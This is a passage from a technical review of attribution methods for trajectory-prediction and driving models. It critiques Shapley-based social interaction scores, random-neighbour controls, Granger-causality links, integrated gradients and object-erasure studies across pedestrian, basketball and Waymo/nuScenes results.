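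$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{j}\,(-\phi_j)\Bigr]$$

where $j$ runs over the neighbours in a scene and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over scenes. The published formula has no minus sign. Since the paper defines the quantity to divide as the error, the formula would, taken literally, pick the most harmful neighbour. The paper's discussion treats positive values as helpful, however, so it must count a fall in error as positive. Jost and colleagues use the opposite convention, in which negative means helpful.

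Makansi and colleagues chose the maximum because usually only a few neighbours influence the target, and averaging over all neighbours would dilute their effect. But the maximum hides harmful neighbours. The score in the worked example would still be 0.20 m if B's value were +1.50 m instead of +0.15 m. A model could therefore have a good score and still predict better with no neighbours. Jost and colleagues later found that helpful and harmful neighbours nearly cancelled out, which this score can't show.

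The score can also be too low. If ten cars in a queue all carry the same information, they share the credit, and the score counts only one car's share.

Noise, by contrast, raises the score as the number of neighbours grows. Suppose no neighbour has any real effect and the measured values scatter independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10 m. With one neighbour per scene, the expected score is zero. The score is the largest value, so it averages about 0.12 m with five neighbours and about 0.19 m with twenty, because there are more chances to draw a high number. Crowded datasets can therefore have higher scores than sparse ones even if neither contains any interaction.

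### The random-neighbour control

Makansi and colleagues compare the score with that of a neighbour that doesn't belong in the scene. They take a random agent from another scene, or from the same scene at another time, and add an edge between it and the target in the interaction graph. This agent can't have affected the target's recorded path, so its value should be close to zero if the model is robust. If real neighbours score no higher than the random one, the model has probably not learned to get useful information from them.

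Makansi and colleagues note in a footnote that a random pedestrian may end up on a collision course with the target. A good model would then predict that the target steers aside. But the real target never met this pedestrian and walked straight on, so the sensible prediction counts as an error. They suggest rules such as keeping random agents away from the target. This would make the control fairer in that respect, but it would also make the test easier to pass, since a model can learn to ignore anyone who is far away.

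The comparison is also uneven, because the score uses the maximum over all the real neighbours while the control uses a single random one. If the scores were pure noise, the highest of ten would usually beat a single draw. This biases the comparison toward finding interaction, so finding no difference between real and random neighbours is more convincing than finding a small one. Adding an equal number of random neighbours and taking their maximum would correct the bias.

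### Sampling the orders

The number of subsets doubles with each additional agent. A scene with 24 agents has $2^{24}$ subsets, or about 16.8 million, and an exact calculation would require running the model once for each.

In practice, researchers sample orders of arrival at random. For each order, they run the model on an empty scene and again after adding each agent. With 24 agents this takes 25 runs and gives one measured change per agent, so a hundred random orders take 2,500 runs. Mitchell and colleagues note that the average over these orders is unbiased and that its error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. In the worked example, A's change is −0.4 m in half of the orders and zero in the rest, so its standard deviation is 0.2 m. A hundred sampled orders would give an estimate of about −0.20 m for A's value, with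 a standard error of 0.02 m.

Running each sampled order backwards as well often makes the estimate more precise. If A arrives after P in one order, it arrives before P in the reverse, so the two changes average to exactly −0.20 m. One pair of opposite orders gives all three values in the example exactly, but only because no effect in the example depends on all three inputs at once. In general, reversal reduces the sampling error if a high value in one order tends to go with a low value in its reverse.

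Even with random orders, Jost and colleagues limited their Shapley analysis of the Waymo data to scenes with at most 24 agents to save computation. This excludes the most crowded scenes. Sampling error can also inflate the social interaction score, because taking the maximum favours neighbours whose values are overestimated.

### Scenes unlike the training data

All these calculations assume that the model's predictions remain sensible when inputs are missing, an assumption that often fails in other fields. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a medical image model whose predictions shifted towards "healthy" when parts of the image were blanked out, even though the tumour remained visible. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) reports that results on such unfamiliar inputs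 depend partly on the network's random initial weights, and proposes a change to the training process as a remedy.

Deleting a pedestrian is less drastic than blanking out part of an image, since the training data also includes streets with fewer people. Some combinations are still odd. If the experimenter deletes the pedestrian at the corner, the car's recorded past still shows it slowing down, now for no visible reason. Half of the weight in each neighbour's value comes from scenes where the target has a motionless past, which might put a stationary car in the middle of a moving lane.

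The problem could be worse in basketball. Every SportVU scene has ten players and a ball, so a model trained on it has no training examples with only three players. If its error rises when players are removed, part of the rise may come from the unfamiliar scene, and the Shapley values would then overstate how much those players helped. Pedestrian models are trained on scenes with varying numbers of neighbours, so this should affect them less. A comparison between basketball and street data could therefore exaggerate how much more the basketball model relies on neighbours.

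Makansi and colleagues partly addressed this concern by testing their own variant of Trajectron++ on SportVU. Instead of deleting players, they replaced them with random ones from other games, which kept the number of players unchanged. The Shapley values changed only slightly, and the conclusions stayed the same. But the random players don't fit the play around them, and the test covers only one model on one dataset, so removal and replacement could still give different results for other models or datasets.

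### The link to Granger causality

Comparing predictions with and without a neighbour resembles a much older test for influence between time series, which the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, define it as follows. A series $X$ Granger-causes a series $Y$ if the past of $X$ improves the prediction of $Y$ even when the predictor already has the past of $Y$ and of every other available series $Z$:

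$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_{t+1} \mid X_{\le t}, Y_{\le t}, Z_{\le t}) < \mathrm{Var}(Y_{t+1} \mid Y_{\le t}, Z_{\le t})$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance that remains after the prediction. Granger's original test fits one model with $X$ and another without it, much like an ablation. Makansi and colleagues use a single trained model and average over subsets of the other inputs, whereas Granger's test always includes all the other inputs.

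Makansi and colleagues list three assumptions that allow a causal reading of Granger's test. The first is that influence takes at least one time step. Butler and colleagues warn that influence can seem instantaneous when the sampling rate is too low. ETH-UCY gives positions every 0.4 seconds, and two pedestrians may well adjust to each other in less time than that.

The test also assumes that no hidden factor influences both agents. For example, two cars may start moving because a traffic light turns green. If the model doesn't receive the state of the light, the car that starts first helps predict the other's motion without influencing it.

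Finally, the prediction has to be optimal, meaning that it uses all the information in the past. No trained network is guaranteed to do this, so a value near zero doesn't rule out an influence.

Even when a predictor is perfect, a strong influence can receive a near-zero value. *Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) discusses two time series that copy each other. An example would be two people who walk or pause together, each repeating at every step what the other did one step earlier. The target's next move then matches the neighbour's last move, but it also matches the target's own move two steps earlier. The neighbour therefore adds nothing to the prediction, although it determines everything the target does. If each person copies wrongly once in a hundred steps, the paper's formulas put the neighbour's predictive benefit at 0.06 bits and its causal strength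 at 0.92 bits, out of a possible 1.

They recommend measuring causal strength by feeding random values into the process that generates the target's behaviour, instead of leaving the neighbour out of the prediction. An experimenter with a trained model can randomise only the model's input. If the model has learned to predict the target from the target's own move two steps ago, neither removing the neighbour nor replacing it with a random one will change the prediction. The agreement between deletion and random replacement on SportVU therefore supports the values as a measure of what the model uses, but doesn't show how strongly the players influenced one another.

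## What Shapley attribution has found about neighbours

Makansi and colleagues applied their Shapley method to four networks. Using neighbours did not noticeably improve any network's accuracy on pedestrian and city-traffic data, but on basketball data it made a large difference to all three networks tested on it. In 2026, Jost and colleagues ran a similar analysis on newer driving models and found that neighbours do change those models' predictions, often for the worse.

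### Pedestrians and city traffic

The four networks were PECNet, Trajectron++, a variant of Trajectron++ that Makansi and colleagues built, and Social-STGCNN, which treats pedestrians as nodes of a graph.

The original Trajectron++ has little capacity for telling neighbours apart. According to *Trajectron++* (2020), it sums the states of all neighbours of one type, such as pedestrians, and feeds the result into an LSTM with 8 hidden units, compared with 32 in the LSTM for the target's own past. If two pedestrians walk towards each other at the same speed, their velocities cancel in the sum, as if both were standing still. The variant Trajectron++Edge encodes each neighbour separately and adds dummy agents to keep the number of neighbours constant. It also has an extra layer for the target's past, so the separate encoding may not explain every difference between the two versions.

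On ETH-UCY, Stanford Drone and nuScenes, the target's past had the largest Shapley value, and the social interaction score was close to zero. A random neighbour scored almost the same as the most helpful real one. This is fairly strong evidence that the models made little use of neighbours, because choosing the most helpful real neighbour tilts the comparison in favour of real ones. But the figures are averages over scenes and types of agent, so a model might still use neighbours in a few unusual scenes.

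Makansi and colleagues also removed all the neighbours at once from the trained models' input. The table gives the errors with and without them. Errors on the street datasets are in metres, except PECNet's on Stanford Drone, which are in pixels. For basketball, only the relative changes matter here.

| Dataset | Model | minADE with | minADE without | NLL with | NLL without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
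| ETH-UCY | Social-STGCNN | 0.45 | 0.45 | −1.05 | −0.95 |
| ETH-UCY | Trajectron++ | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| ETH-UCY | Trajectron++Edge | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.39 | −0.41 |
| Stanford Drone | PECNet | 9.29 | 9.28 | – | – |
| Stanford Drone | Trajectron++ | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Stanford Drone | Trajectron++Edge | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| nuScenes | Trajectron++ | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
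| nuScenes | Trajectron++Edge | 0.26 | 0.26 | −1.28 | −1.26 |
| SportVU | PECNet | 7.95 | 9.78 | – | – |
| SportVU | Trajectron++ | 4.86 | 6.62 | 5.99 | 6.77 |
| SportVU | Trajectron++Edge | 4.78 | 7.49 | 5.97 | 7.19 |

One of the differences printed in the paper has the wrong sign. For Trajectron++Edge on ETH-UCY, subtracting −0.41 from −0.39 gives +0.02, but the paper prints −0.02. Neighbours therefore made that model's NLL slightly worse, not better. The other differences match the entries up to rounding, and a change of 0.02 doesn't affect the conclusions.

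Social-STGCNN is a more interesting exception because neighbours improve its NLL by 0.10 but leave its minADE unchanged. With neighbours, it gave the true path about 10% more probability density, the largest effect of neighbours on any of the street datasets. The table gives no margins of error, so the difference may be partly noise. If it is real, the paper's abstract is slightly too strong in describing the target's past as "the only feature used" on these benchmarks.

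*It Is Not the Journey but the Destination* (2020) explains that PECNet predicts an endpoint from the target's own past and uses neighbours only to fill in the path to that endpoint. Removing neighbours therefore can't move the endpoint, whatever the model has learned, and PECNet's final error on Stanford Drone was 15.93 pixels with or without them.

The PECNet paper nevertheless reported that adding social pooling, the layers that combine information from different pedestrians, lowered the average error on Stanford Drone from 10.56 to 10.23 pixels. Deleting the neighbours from a trained model changed the error by only 0.01 pixels. These results are compatible because the pooling layers also process the target's own features, so they add capacity even when no neighbours are present. That extra capacity may account for most of the improvement.

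Two further experiments on ETH-UCY support the result of the deletion test. Makansi and colleagues retrained Trajectron++ without neighbours, and its average error stayed at 0.30 m. In the ETH scene, the error fell from 0.61 m to 0.58 m. They also replaced the model's edge encoder with a module that learns which agents influence one another, and tested this version on the university scene with three settings. The error was 0.31 or 0.32 m with the learned connections and 0.30 m after deleting them.

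### Basketball

Deleting the other players and the ball raised minADE by 23% for PECNet, 36% for Trajectron++ and 57% for Trajectron++Edge. The target's past still had the largest Shapley value, but the most helpful neighbour now had a much higher value than a random neighbour.

The difference between the architectures is even clearer in their final errors. PECNet's error stayed at 17.38, as its design guarantees. Trajectron++'s rose from 5.31 to 8.98, and Trajectron++Edge's more than doubled, from 5.22 to 11.18.

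Trajectron++Edge relies more on the other players than Trajectron++ does, but it is hardly more accurate. With everyone present, its minADE is 4.78, compared with 4.86 for Trajectron++. Most of the extra reliance comes from a larger error when the other players are missing. A high social interaction score therefore doesn't mean that a model is better.

In their 2022 study, Makansi and colleagues illustrate the Shapley values with two scenes. In one, the target's own past accounts for nearly all of the model's accuracy, and the other players contribute almost nothing. In the other, a counterattack, the ball and three players involved in the attack improve the prediction, while the target's past matters relatively little. Another player, agent 6 in the figure, runs to the right while the target is about to go the opposite way, and including this player makes the prediction worse. Jost and colleagues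 later found such harmful neighbours in traffic.

### Can the models reason about interactions?

In their abstract, Makansi and colleagues describe the models as "unable to reason about interactions" on standard benchmarks, but add that they do pick up interactions to some extent in a task that has more of them. Trajectron++ learned to use neighbours from basketball data but not from street data, so the first statement, quoted alone, wrongly suggests that the networks lack the ability. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that training on these street datasets produced models that got next to nothing from neighbours.

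It is also uncertain whether the basketball models reason about interactions. Ten players tend to move up and down the court together, so the others' paths indicate which way the target is likely to move. A model could improve its predictions by following this shared direction without identifying who is guarding whom. Agent 6's effect would fit that explanation, since a player who runs against the target's direction would pull such a prediction the wrong way.

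Makansi and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference between streets and basketball. One is that interactions are rarer on the street. To support this, they use the error of a Kalman filter, a measure of difficulty from *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors* (2021). Large errors are far more common in SportVU than in ETH-UCY. But a large error shows only that the target changed speed or direction, not that another player caused the change.

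The other reason is that pedestrians are mostly heading somewhere and interact mainly to avoid bumping into each other, while reacting to other players is essential to basketball. This seems plausible, but the experiments don't separate it from the difference in frequency.

### A Waymo model that ranks neighbours above the past

*Scene-Aware Explainable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of the same Shapley method to its own model, trained on Waymo data. The model uses diffusion, gradually turning random noise into a predicted path. The map had the largest Shapley value, followed by traffic signs (mainly traffic lights), neighbours and the target's own past. This nearly reverses the 2022 ranking.

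They say the past ranks low because it becomes largely redundant once the model has the map. That can't be the whole explanation, because a map shows where a car can go but not how fast it is going. Following Makansi and colleagues, they also took the highest value in each scene for neighbours and traffic signs but the average for the past and the map. This favours cues with several candidates per scene, which might be part of the reason neighbours outrank the past.

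Their ablation gives better evidence that neighbours matter. Removing the module that processes neighbours raised the scene-level average error by 21%, from 0.850 to 1.025, but raised the final error by only 3%, from 1.740 to 1.798. Errors usually grow over the course of a prediction, so the final error should have risen at least as much. The size of the benefit is therefore doubtful, though both errors rose without the module.

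### Helpful and harmful neighbours

Jost and colleagues examined five driving models. They tested QEANet and LAformer on nuScenes, and MTR and EDA on Waymo data, training five copies of each with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made in training. To save computation, they trained MTR and EDA on only 20% of the Waymo training data. They trained three copies of the fifth model, BeTop, which predicts the motion of two interacting agents jointly, on the full Waymo dataset.

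They computed a Shapley value for each neighbour from the change in negative log-likelihood (NLL). They call a helpful neighbour, which lowers the NLL, a "Super Agent", and a harmful one, which raises it, a "Confounding Agent".

The insertion test starts with no neighbours and adds them in order of their Shapley values, the most helpful first. For QEANet on nuScenes, the error fell as a few helpful neighbours were added, then rose as many others followed, which means that not all neighbours helped. On the validation data, which the model hadn't trained on, the rise almost cancelled the fall.

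This curve would fall and then rise even if the effects were random, because it plots a mixture of good and bad effects sorted from best to worst. But harmful neighbours had a much weaker effect in the training data, which suggests that QEANet had learned coincidences between neighbours and targets that didn't carry over to new scenes.

Jost and colleagues then compared each model's error with all neighbours, with only the helpful ones and with none. The table gives minADE in metres. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how much of the benefit from helpful neighbours is lost when the harmful ones are included too.

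| Model | Dataset | All | Only helpful | None | Benefit lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 | 59% |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 | 46% |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 | 3% |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 | 3% |
| BeTop | Waymo, joint | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 | 25% |

The helpful neighbours alone reduce QEANet's error by 15.5 cm, and adding the rest increases it by 9.2 cm. Comparing all neighbours with none would show only the net reduction of 6.3 cm and badly underestimate how much QEANet responds to neighbours.

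MTR and EDA behave very differently. Deleting all neighbours raises their errors by 28% and 25%, so neighbours clearly matter to both. But keeping only the helpful ones lowers MTR's error by just 5 mm, compared with a standard deviation of 26 mm between training runs, and leaves its miss rate unchanged. The abstract's warning that many surrounding agents degrade accuracy may be true of these models if one counts individual neighbours, but together the harmful neighbours do almost no measurable harm to minADE.

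The Waymo figures warrant caution too. The analysis of MTR and EDA left out scenes with more than 24 agents, where irrelevant neighbours are probably most common. The results for these models also don't include NLL, which might have revealed harm that minADE misses.

The benefit of having any neighbours at all may also be overstated. Removing them raised the standard deviation of error across training runs from 3 to 50 mm for EDA and from 26 to 85 mm for MTR. This suggests that the models' predictions are erratic on empty roads, which are rare in the training data. Part of the 25% to 28% increase in error could therefore come from that unfamiliarity rather than from the missing information.

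For BeTop, Jost and colleagues kept the two target agents and removed all the others, which raised the error by 24%. Because both targets remained, this figure doesn't measure how much their pasts help to predict each other, although much of the interaction should be between them.

### Agreement between training runs

If a neighbour really carries useful information, separately trained copies of a model should benefit from it. Jost and colleagues tested this by counting in how many of QEANet's five copies each neighbour lowered the NLL:

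$$r_i = \frac{\text{number of copies in which } \phi_i < 0}{5}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the neighbour's Shapley value. If all five copies use the same neighbours in the same way, most values of $r_i$ will be 0 or 1. If each sign is an independent coin toss, the copies will all agree on only 6% of neighbours and split three to two on 63%.

Independently trained copies of QEANet agreed on which neighbours help about as often as chance would predict. Yet their accuracy was nearly identical, with an average error of 1.053 m and a standard deviation of 0.010 m. An accuracy score alone therefore can't show which neighbours a given copy will respond to.

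Randomness in the prediction step doesn't explain the disagreement. QEANet's predictions vary slightly each time it runs, so Jost and colleagues also ran a single trained copy with five seeds. Most neighbours helped in nearly all the runs or in nearly none.

Similar disagreement occurs in other fields. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared networks of nearly equal accuracy that differed only in their random initial weights, and found that attribution methods often gave markedly different results for them. Disagreement between seeds is therefore probably a general feature of neural networks, though it matters more when the networks predict traffic.

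The agreement rate uses only the sign of each value, so a car that changes the NLL by 0.001 counts as much as one that changes it by 5. If a scene has one important neighbour and nineteen that hardly matter, all five copies could agree on the important one and the rate would still be close to chance, because the signs of the other nineteen would be more or less random. The result therefore shows that the copies disagree about most neighbours, which is less alarming than disagreement about the important ones. Weighting neighbours by the size of their effect would show whether the copies disagree about those too.

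### Choosing neighbours with the future in hand

The results with only helpful neighbours also need care, because identifying those neighbours requires the true future, which no real predictor has. Jost and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as a theoretical performance.

Part of the improvement would appear even if the model were perfect. In the example of the car and the pedestrian at the corner, suppose drivers wait for her in 70 of 100 such scenes. A perfect model assigns a 70% probability to waiting when its input includes the pedestrian. Suppose it would assign only 10% without her. In the 30 scenes where the car drives on, deleting the pedestrian raises the probability of the true outcome from 30% to 90%, so she counts as harmful there. The NLL in each case is as follows.

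| Pedestrian in the input | Car waits (70 scenes) | Car drives on (30 scenes) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| Never | 2.30 | 0.11 | 1.64 |
| Only when helpful | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Without knowing the future, no model with the same information can do better than 0.61 on average. Choosing the input after seeing the outcome gives 0.28. By the measure used for the five driving models, the best possible model would lose 24% of the benefit to "harmful" neighbours, even though it uses them correctly.

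Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) proved in *Don't be fooled* that this can happen whenever an attribution method uses the true answer. The features it selects can predict that answer better than all the features together, because the method drops those that are evidence against it. In one of their examples, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital. Leaving the word "denies" out of a note that the patient denies chest pain raises the apparent chance to 80%. They also found the effect in tests on clinical data.

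In the nuScenes results, harmful neighbours cancel the largest share of the benefit on NLL, the score Jost and colleagues used to pick the helpful neighbours. The share is 67% for QEANet and 75% for LAformer. On minADE, it is 59% and 46% for the best of ten paths, and only 12% for LAformer's best of five. Such selection could produce this pattern, but NLL also responds to changes in probability that minADE ignores, so selection may not be the only reason.

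One way to measure the effect of selection would be to add random neighbours from other scenes, keep the ones that happen to reduce the error, and see how much it falls. Any improvement would come from selection, because those neighbours can't contain real information about the target.

However, selection can't explain the difference between training and validation data, since Jost and colleagues selected neighbours in the same way on both. It also can't explain why separately trained copies disagree, because perfect models would all give the same probabilities and so agree on which neighbours helped in each scene. QEANet very likely does respond to irrelevant neighbours, but the 9.2 cm gap is an upper estimate of what it could gain by learning to ignore them.

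### How the 2022 and 2026 findings fit together

Much of the difference probably comes from the data. The basketball results had already shown that the same network can use neighbours after training on one dataset and not benefit from them after training on another. The clearest benefits in 2026 are on Waymo data, which is larger and more varied than the older street datasets. *UniTraj* (2024), a framework for comparing driving datasets, counts about 1.8 million training trajectories in Waymo and 32,000 in nuScenes. Its difficulty measure, also based on a Kalman filter, puts about 42% of nuScenes cases in the easiest group, compared with about 24% of Waymo cases. Waymo also has roughly twice the share of left and right turns that nuScenes has.

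Dataset size may also explain why harmful neighbours are a bigger problem on nuScenes. Even a fifth of the Waymo training data is about eleven times as large as nuScenes, so a model has many more chances to learn that a parked van across the road usually doesn't matter. BeTop doesn't fit this explanation well, because it trained on all of the Waymo data and still lost a quarter of the benefit, though on a different task.

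Both studies used nuScenes, so data can't fully explain why their results differ. On that dataset, deleting neighbours didn't change the minADE of either version of Trajectron++, but it raised QEANet's by 6% and LAformer's by 8%. Architecture could be the reason. The original Trajectron++ adds its neighbours together before encoding them, which makes it hard to pick out the one that matters. But Trajectron++Edge encodes them separately, and deleting them had no effect on its minADE either, so separate encoding isn't enough to make a model use its neighbours.

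The tasks may also have differed. The 2022 models had errors of 0.26 and 0.49 m on nuScenes, compared with about 1 m for the 2026 models. Jost and colleagues predicted vehicles six seconds ahead, while Makansi and colleagues averaged over agent types. If the 2022 task was easier, the models may have needed little beyond the target's past.

The models in Makansi and colleagues' 2022 study most likely got very little from any neighbour. Their errors didn't change when the researchers deleted all neighbours at once, which could also happen if helpful and harmful neighbours balanced out. But that wouldn't explain the models' near-zero social interaction scores. These scores count only the most helpful neighbour in each scene, so they would have been clearly positive if the models had regularly gained from one neighbour and lost from another. QEANet, by contrast, gets useful information from some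 neighbours but loses much of the benefit by responding to others.

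## Attribution of speed, map and scene objects

The Shapley studies treated each agent's whole track as one input, so they can't show whether a model uses the agent's speed, heading or position. Splitting every track and lane into separate numbers produces thousands of inputs, and adding them one at a time in even a single sampled order would take thousands of runs of the model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method for neural networks in general. It needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations, because each one covers all the inputs at once.

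### From a baseline to the real input

A gradient measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. Schöller and colleagues used gradients to compare past time steps. But the gradient is zero for any input whose effect has levelled off. Suppose a model predicts the probability that a car will clear a crossing before a pedestrian arrives, and this probability rises steadily from 0 for a stationary car to 1 at 10 m/s, then stays at 1 for higher speeds. For a car at 20 m/s, the gradient is zero even though the prediction depends entirely on the car's speed.

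Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a baseline, an input that stands for missing information, and moving in equal steps to the real input. Take a baseline speed of zero and four steps, with the gradient measured in the middle of each, at 2.5, 7.5, 12.5 and 17.5 m/s. The gradients are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, which average 0.05. Multiplying by the full change in speed, 20 m/s, gives 1, so speed gets credit for the entire rise in probability. With ever smaller steps, the attribution to input $i$ becomes

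$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $x$ is the real input, $x'$ the baseline, $F$ the quantity to explain and $\alpha$ the position on the straight line between the two inputs. The attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, much as Shapley values do. Several sets of axioms single out this formula, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of them fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. They also take the baseline as given.

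For images, the usual baseline is a black image. An all-zero baseline is less neutral for traffic data, because a velocity of zero describes a stopped car and, if coordinates are centred on the target, a position of zero puts a neighbour on top of it. When a car is waiting at a red light, its speed equals the baseline speed. The difference between them, $x_i - x'_i$, is then zero, so speed receives no attribution, even if the prediction is right only because the model used the fact that the car was stationary.

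### VectorNet on unfamiliar roads

Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) applied integrated gradients to VectorNet in *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation*. VectorNet is a graph network that splits tracks and map lines into short vectors, each with start and end coordinates, a type code and an identity number. Track vectors also include a motion state, which includes speed, heading and vehicle size. They set $F$ to the negative squared error, so their attributions measure contributions to accuracy rather than to the output.

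Their baseline sets type codes and identity numbers to zero and adds random noise to the real coordinates, speeds and headings. VectorNet predicted much worse from this baseline than from all zeros, which suits a baseline meant to carry no information. But a neighbour with a distorted position and speed is still present, and it may mislead the model. Part of the attribution to the real neighbour then reflects the lack of distortion rather than the neighbour's presence. The formula also gives the noise the same standard deviation for every continuous feature. Unless the features were rescaled first, noise that moves a car by a plausible distance in metres would make a heading in radians meaningless.

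Lu and colleagues trained one model on each of six sites in the INTERACTION dataset and tested every model on all six. The sites were the on-ramp and the main carriageway of a Chinese expressway, two American intersections without signals, a roundabout in the United States and another in Germany. The models predicted three seconds of motion from one second of history. A prediction counted as a miss if its endpoint was off by more than 1 m sideways or by more than 1 to 2 m lengthwise, depending on speed. Averaged over the six models, the miss rate was 22% at the site where a model had trained and 60% at the other five.

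The distance errors are hard to use. At the on-ramp, the model from the main carriageway missed by at least a metre in 72% of cases, yet the paper reports a mean final error of 0.28 m. This may be because the printed formula takes the minimum over the samples in a batch.

The attributions cover the models that performed worst and best at unfamiliar sites, both tested at the same American intersection. The averages over the other five sites are calculated from the published miss rates.

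| | Trained on the expressway | Trained on the US roundabout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miss rate at its own site | 10% | 21% |
| Average miss rate at the other five sites | 79% | 44% |
| Miss rate at the test intersection | 89% | 53% |
| Attribution to the target's past | 68% | 58% |
| Attribution to other agents | 28% | 26% |
| Attribution to the map | 4% | 16% |

In both models, the motion state received the most weight, followed by the coordinates. This fits the earlier finding that a pedestrian's latest movement contains nearly all the information a network can use from the past.

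Lu and colleagues conclude that the expressway model failed because it made little use of the map. This is plausible, since a model can do well on a main carriageway by following the surrounding traffic. But the attribution measures gains in accuracy, and a model that misinterprets an unfamiliar map will gain little from it. The map's low share could therefore be a result of the failure rather than its cause. The roundabout model also had about twice as many training examples, and two models are too few to separate these explanations.

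Individual scenes show that a large attribution to an input doesn't mean the model uses it well. In one, a model trained on the expressway, where it had never encountered stop lines, gave them high weight at an intersection and predicted badly. In another, a model gave high weight to an irrelevant vehicle and little to the road edge beside the turning target, and the path it predicted for the target left the lane.

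The 26 to 28% for other agents does not necessarily contradict Makansi and colleagues' near-zero scores, because Makansi and colleagues deleted neighbours, while Lu and colleagues distorted them. VectorNet's error might hardly change if its neighbours were deleted instead.

### Map and signals in later models

The map mattered far more to a model that Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Representations*, trained on nuScenes. Their network puts lanes, vehicles and pedestrians into one graph and predicts six seconds ahead. They hid growing shares of the lanes or of the other agents' recorded frames from the trained model and measured minADE with five predictions:

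| Share still visible | Lanes hidden | Agents hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.27 m | 1.27 m |
| 95% | 1.36 m | 1.30 m |
| 50% | 2.11 m | 1.34 m |
| 0% | 2.72 m | 1.38 m |

Hiding one in twenty lane segments worsened the model's predictions almost as much as hiding all other agents. This is largely because the model builds each prediction by choosing a route through the lane graph, so deleting lanes removes possible predictions as well as a cue. Removing the map from Snapshot, a small network that depends less on it, increased the error by only 8 cm.

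Carrasco Limeros and colleagues also noticed that their model put strong weight on roadside people and vehicles that took no part in the traffic. They suggest that these agents marked the edge of the road, since the map input contained only lane centre lines. If so, a model can rely on neighbouring agents without using any interaction between them and the agent it is predicting.

In the 2024 diffusion model by Liu and colleagues, which predicts eight seconds ahead on Waymo data, the map ranked first by Shapley value and the target's own past ranked last. Their ablation supports most of that ranking. Removing the map module raised the scene-level average error by 46%, compared with 28% for the signal module and 21% for neighbours. The ablation did not test the target's past. Signals mattered most when vehicles stopped or turned, and hardly at all on irregular roads, which have few signals.

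These results come from 2022 and 2024 models, and neither study tested whether a network with a different architecture would give the same ranking. The ranking probably also depends on the length of the forecast. A car's current speed and heading largely determine where it ends up over VectorNet's three seconds, but over six or eight seconds it may reach a junction, where its position depends on where the lanes go and whether the light is red.

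### Systems that plan from camera images

End-to-end driving systems plan a car's path from its camera images instead of from finished tracks. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied three of these systems, UniAD, GenAD and BridgeAD, on the nuScenes validation scenes. They asked whether the pattern of a system's reliance on its inputs could predict a bad plan.

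They divided the six camera images into small regions and ranked the regions by their importance to the planned path. A region ranked high if keeping it preserved the path and removing it changed the path, so the ranking measures reliance through changes in the model's output. They then summarized each attribution map with three numbers: how concentrated the attribution was over all the images, how far it spread within each image, and how unevenly it was distributed across the cameras.

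Combined, the three numbers had a rank correlation of about 0.30 with the error of the planned path. The combined risk score was higher for a plan that led to a collision than for a collision-free plan about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures held on scenes left out of the fitting. When Yang and colleagues flagged the tenth of cases with the highest predicted error, they caught 40 to 42% of the tenth with the highest actual error.

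Speed could explain the link between attribution and error, because a fast car covers more ground and its planned path can be further off. For UniAD, the car's current speed alone had a correlation of 0.399 with the error, higher than the 0.299 for the attribution numbers. For BridgeAD and GenAD, the correlation with speed was below 0.07. Yang and colleagues therefore fitted models with ten scene properties, including speed, and then added the attribution numbers. For UniAD, this raised the correlation from 0.405 to 0.478, so attribution predicted part of the error that speed and the other properties didn't.

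The same comparison is less convincing for GenAD. Speed alone distinguished its collisions 65% of the time, while the model with all ten properties did so only 48% of the time, which is worse than chance. That model evidently fitted badly, so it is a weak baseline. The computation also takes roughly three to twenty minutes per case, depending on the system, so the warning would come far too late to be useful to the car.

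Yang and colleagues' statistics describe how reliance is spread but don't identify which objects receive it. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested individual objects by using an image generator to erase one at a time from 210 nuScenes scenes and fill the gap with plausible background. They ran each picture through Alpamayo 1, NVIDIA's vision-language-action model, which combines a language model with a network that generates driving paths. For each object, they measured the average distance between the model's mean paths with and without that object in the scene.

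| Erased object | Number | Average shift of the path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m |

Larger objects tended to have larger effects, but traffic lights ranked above cars despite their small size. Erasing a red light moved the path by 0.76 m on average, compared with 0.23 m for a green one, though software could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights. One would expect this pattern from a model that waits at red lights.

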